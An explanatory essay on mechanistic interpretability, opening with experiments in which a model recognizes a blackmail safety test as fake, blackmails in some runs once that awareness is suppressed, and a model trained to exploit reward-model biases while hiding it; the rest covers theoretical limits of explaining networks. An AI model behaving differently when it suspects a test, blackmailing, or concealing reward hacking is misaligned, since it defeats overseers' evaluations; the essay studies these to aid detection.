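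The J-lens also helped researchers study whether a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. In a standard safety test, a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it said that the situation was a test, so the result could not show what it would do if it thought the situation was real. The lens had detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the model's activations early in the prompt. When researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

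The experiment shows that the original rate of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test. Repeating the same test any number of times would not have revealed this. The 7% rate is not a forecast of real behaviour, because removing a few dozen directions at every token may disturb the model in other ways. Even with those directions removed, the model refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

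The researchers also tried the lens on a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in those of a model without the hidden goal. The logit lens did not show them. This was an easier test than finding an unknown goal, because the researchers knew which two words to count.

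### Complete understanding or useful answers

Barez and colleagues describe six orientations within mechanistic interpretability, two of which have different goals for the field. Researchers who favor *pragmatic* interpretability pick a task that stands in for a real safety problem, such as finding a goal that someone has planted in a model, and judge methods by how much they help. Those who favor *ambitious* interpretability aim for a complete account of the mechanisms, like the one for modular addition. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on modular addition, now leads the Google DeepMind team that took the pragmatic approach.

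Pragmatists can point out that the complete explanation covers only one layer and one kind of sum, and that it took a great deal of manual work. Nobody has a full account of a model that writes ordinary English, though Hilton's estimate that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model may be too gloomy. Yet incomplete tools were enough to find the cause of the language bug. Researchers who develop attribution graphs argue on the website Neuronpedia that existing tools are good enough to answer many important questions, and that using them will show which improvements matter. A practical task also lets researchers compare a tool with a simpler method. Without the comparison to linear probes, they might have gone on judging autoencoders by how sensible their features looked.

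The main argument for ambitious reverse-engineering is that partial explanations can leave out something important. When the 67-million-weight model ran on only its needed pieces, it lost as much accuracy as it had gained over the last 88% of its training. The missing part could easily include a rare but dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Success on practical tasks can also mislead, because a method that finds planted goals may not find goals that arise on their own. Pragmatists will also need better tools later, and the work of developing them may be hard to justify by its results on current tasks.

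The two sides disagree more about where to direct effort than about what the tools can do today. All three findings about Claude began with a specific suspicion, and in each case the researchers could check the internal evidence against something else, such as the training data or a change in behaviour. But the J-lens researchers say they are not comfortable claiming that their tool is sufficient to show that a model has no harmful plan. A behaviour that training has made automatic might never involve the words the lens can read.

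## Limits on any explanation of a network

Better tools might reveal the kind of plan that the J-lens could miss, but some limits would remain even with perfect tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can already measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment and intervene at any point. Even so, a network may have no short description, or several that conflict. The best description may take too long to find, and people may not understand it.

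### Most functions have no short description

A bank's loan form with ten yes-or-no questions can be completed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A rule for deciding loans assigns either approval or refusal to each completed form, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

A computer can store any description of a rule, whether in English, code or logic, as a string of bits. The number of strings of at most 1,000 bits is

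2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1

Each string describes at most one rule, so the share of rules with such a description is less than

2¹⁰⁰¹ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 / 2²³

Fewer than 1 rule in 8 million has an exact explanation of 1,000 bits or less, and even 1,000 bits is only slightly shorter than a plain list of the rule's 1,024 answers, which takes 1,024 bits. So for almost every rule, no exact explanation is much shorter than the list.

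Even if we allow some errors, almost all rules still have no short description. Suppose a description may be wrong on up to 102 of the 1,024 forms, or about 10%. Each description then covers up to about 2⁴⁷⁹ rules instead of one, but all the descriptions of at most 500 bits together still cover fewer than 1 rule in 17 trillion.

Trained networks differ from typical rules, so we can't conclude that premise 4 is true of nearly all of them. Nobody could learn a typical rule from examples, because someone who knew its answers to 1,000 of the forms would know nothing about its answers to the other 24. A network that predicts the repayments of new applicants must have found some regularity, which a description can use, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly define structure as compressibility. A pendulum's positions over an hour, for example, would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting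 position are enough to reproduce them.

A network's success on new cases shows that a description shorter than a list of the answers for every possible input exists, but the network's weights already provide one. If each input consists of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, the list would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries, while a network with a million 16-bit weights takes only 16 million bits. People want an explanation much shorter than the weights, and good predictions don't guarantee that one exists. For example, a complete description of a language model that has memorised a million birthdays must include those birthdays.

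### The conjecture that networks are understandable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can understand neural networks the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they offer no argument that it is.

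*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) gives one reason to expect helpful structure. It cites a theorem about functions that break down into a manageable number of smaller functions, each depending on only a few variables. Every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down this way, and deep networks of reasonable size can approximate such functions.

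This is a fairly weak reason for optimism. "Manageable" here means that the number of parts grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which could still allow billions of parts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any part resembles a concept that people have. Gauderis and colleagues accept that a concise description may be hard for a person to interpret, and their formal results don't assume that explanatory optimism is true.

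### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If understanding a network means being able to describe it more briefly, that understanding should also shorten a proof that the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on very small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers. The 151 networks, trained from different starting weights, had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

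The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less. If the two largest inputs are 21 and 20 and the others are much smaller, 21 gets about 77% of the attention, enough to make it the likely output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute that minimum. The table shows three of the strategies, with averages over the 151 networks.

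| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: it runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| The account of attention and copying as well | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five points. It shows that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The third proof is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 more points, because its explanation of the network is only approximately true and the proof must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

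This gives a fairly objective test of an explanation. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation tended to guarantee higher accuracy. A vague or mistaken explanation would lead to a long proof or a poor guarantee, even if it sounded convincing.

The main obstacle was that small errors can compound. Gross and colleagues replaced each of the four matrices multiplied together in one part of the attention calculation with a simple approximation, and the errors were small. But the proof had to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a network could be reliable without anyone being able to explain why briefly.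 They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

Researchers have since extended the approach to harder tasks. Nanda and colleagues had worked out what the MLP layer contributes to modular addition, but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how and supports the explanation with a formal proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models is writing these proofs by hand. The paper proposes generating them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once.

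### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Even when an explanation is short, other explanations could fit the network's behavior equally well. Suppose a bank sends an application to a human reviewer when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a default, a rule logicians call XOR. One way to compute this is to check that at least one agency reports a default and that they don't both do so. Another is to check whether only the first reports a default, then whether only the second does, and send the application to the reviewer if either is true. Both methods always give the same answer, so we could only find out which one a network uses by looking inside it.

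In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations, or 45,543 ways in all.

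They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

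These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap. XOR is also unusually easy to explain in several ways, since it has only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model computes far more than four functions with the same neurons, which might rule out many rival explanations. But it is also far larger, which could allow more of them, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

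Stricter tests should also help, because running a circuit alone doesn't account for what the removed parts were doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that the activations an explanation predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. A circuit that reached the right answer through different activations would fail. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a different explanation for having one extra neuron.

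The choice between the remaining rival explanations matters for some purposes and not for others. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, two explanations of a network that assesses loan applications could be equally good for telling an applicant what to change. But an engineer who wanted to remove one step of the network's calculation would need to know where the network performs it.

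### When the translation does the work

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

If the translation between an algorithm and a network can be as complicated as needed, any algorithm for a task provably matches any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. Intuitively, if a layer's activations still identify the input, a complicated enough translation can work out what the algorithm would do next and choose activations that produce that result,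 so the translation does the computation that is attributed to the network.

In experiments, a candidate algorithm could match even a network that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, Juana. The candidate algorithm first records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

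The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but a learned translation may still fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested theirs on names that were not in its training data, it mostly failed. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good defence, as it is when training the network itself. Another defence is to allow only linear translations, but this assumes that the network stores information linearly. If it doesn't, the restricted search may miss a real variable, while an unrestricted search will find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues have no general way to choose between these risks.

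Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some can link causally unrelated features so that the combination imitates a variable the researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural.

Philosophers raised a similar problem before it became a practical one for neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple definitions of computation are trivial, because almost any physical system can count as running almost any program if one is free to choose how to label its states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that the problem returns for neural networks if the labelling is completely unconstrained. Philosophers usually responded to Putnam and Searle by adding conditions on the labelling. Interpretability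 researchers have to do the same, and they need evidence about how networks store information to decide which conditions are right.

### Explanations that take too long to find

Suppose the bank wants to tell a refused applicant the smallest set of her answers that guaranteed the refusal, whatever her other answers were. Computer scientists call such a set a *sufficient reason*. With ten yes-or-no questions, checking whether three answers are sufficient means trying all 2⁷ = 128 ways to answer the others. With 100 questions, checking a set of ten means trying 2⁹⁰ ways. At a billion a second, checking just this one set, out of an enormous number of possible sets, would take about 39 billion years.

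For a points card, one can find the smallest sufficient reason without trying everything, by keeping the answers that counted most against her. But Pablo Barceló and co-authors proved in 2020 that finding it is computationally hard for neural networks. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. The problem is hard even for decision trees, so it isn't peculiar to black boxes.

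Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour has the same difficulty. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of this problem are computationally hard, and that for some, even finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is hard. Méloux and colleagues cite this work as a sign that reverse-engineering may have fundamental limits. In some of their own experiments, with at most five neurons per hidden layer, they had to skip the largest circuits because there were too many to test.

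However, a hardness proof concerns the worst case. It typically constructs networks whose smallest circuit encodes the answer to a difficult puzzle, and no one has shown that training on loans or text produces such networks. Software routinely solves large practical cases of other problems that are hard in the same sense. An explanation also doesn't need the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues' pruning program found a 12-node circuit for closing strings, with no guarantee that 11 nodes would be too few.

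Sampling is often good enough too. If the bank fixes ten of the applicant's answers, fills in the other 90 at random 3,000 times and gets a refusal every time, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the possible forms with those ten answers would be approved. That is practically a guarantee for the applicant, but not for an engineer who has to rule out a dangerous behaviour on every input, because 0.1% of 2⁹⁰ is still about 10²⁴ forms. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour in a network could also deliberately aim for the hard cases.

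*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) shows that designers can make a network easier to check by having its predictions depend on the input only through a few concepts. If 100 yes-or-no pixels affect the answer only through ten yes-or-no concepts, checking how the concepts determine the answer takes 1,024 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Someone still has to check that the network computes the concepts correctly and that no other information about the input reaches the prediction. Concept bottleneck models often fail the second check, a problem known as leakage.

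### Correct descriptions that nobody understands

A reader may not understand a description even if it is short, unique and easy to find. Barbiero and colleagues call a function interpretable to a user if that user, after translating the inputs into familiar terms, reaches the same answers as the function. By this definition any function is interpretable in principle, since some possible user could follow it, but actual people may not be able to.

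The proofs by Gross and colleagues show that an account of a network can be correct without helping anyone understand it. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs measures its accuracy exactly but doesn't explain how it works. Even a shorter proof, with two million operations, would take a person 24 days to follow at one operation a second. The explanation people can understand, "attend to the largest number and copy it", is less precise than any of the proofs.

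Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, but that nobody understands why it works. Physicists have a complete description of the design but lack an idea that would make sense of it. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science".

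Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the worst version of this problem by dividing the concepts a network uses into three sets. People already have some of these concepts and could learn others with effort or a good explanation. The rest are *alien concepts*, which people could never grasp. Explanatory optimism amounts to the claim that few or no alien concepts are important to what networks do.

The best-known attempt to teach people a network's concepts used AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned by playing against itself. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and co-authors looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to particular choices of move. They kept concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better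 on a new set of puzzles.

This is encouraging evidence that some of a network's knowledge is new to experts and that they can learn it. But the sample was only four players, and practice with this kind of puzzle may account for part of the gain. The researchers also dropped concepts that the earlier AlphaZero couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never faced the ones most likely to be alien.

It is also unclear what the players learned. Someone can learn to choose AlphaZero's move without being able to say why it is good, in which case the person's choice is as unexplained as the computer's. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas explicitly, according to Newsroom America, but it is hard to judge how completely. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would not be satisfied with a method that they couldn't explain to one another.

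Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps built with AI, could break difficult solutions into pieces small enough to follow. A physicist could then check every piece but might still not see why the whole works. Creel gave a similar warning about tracing a program.
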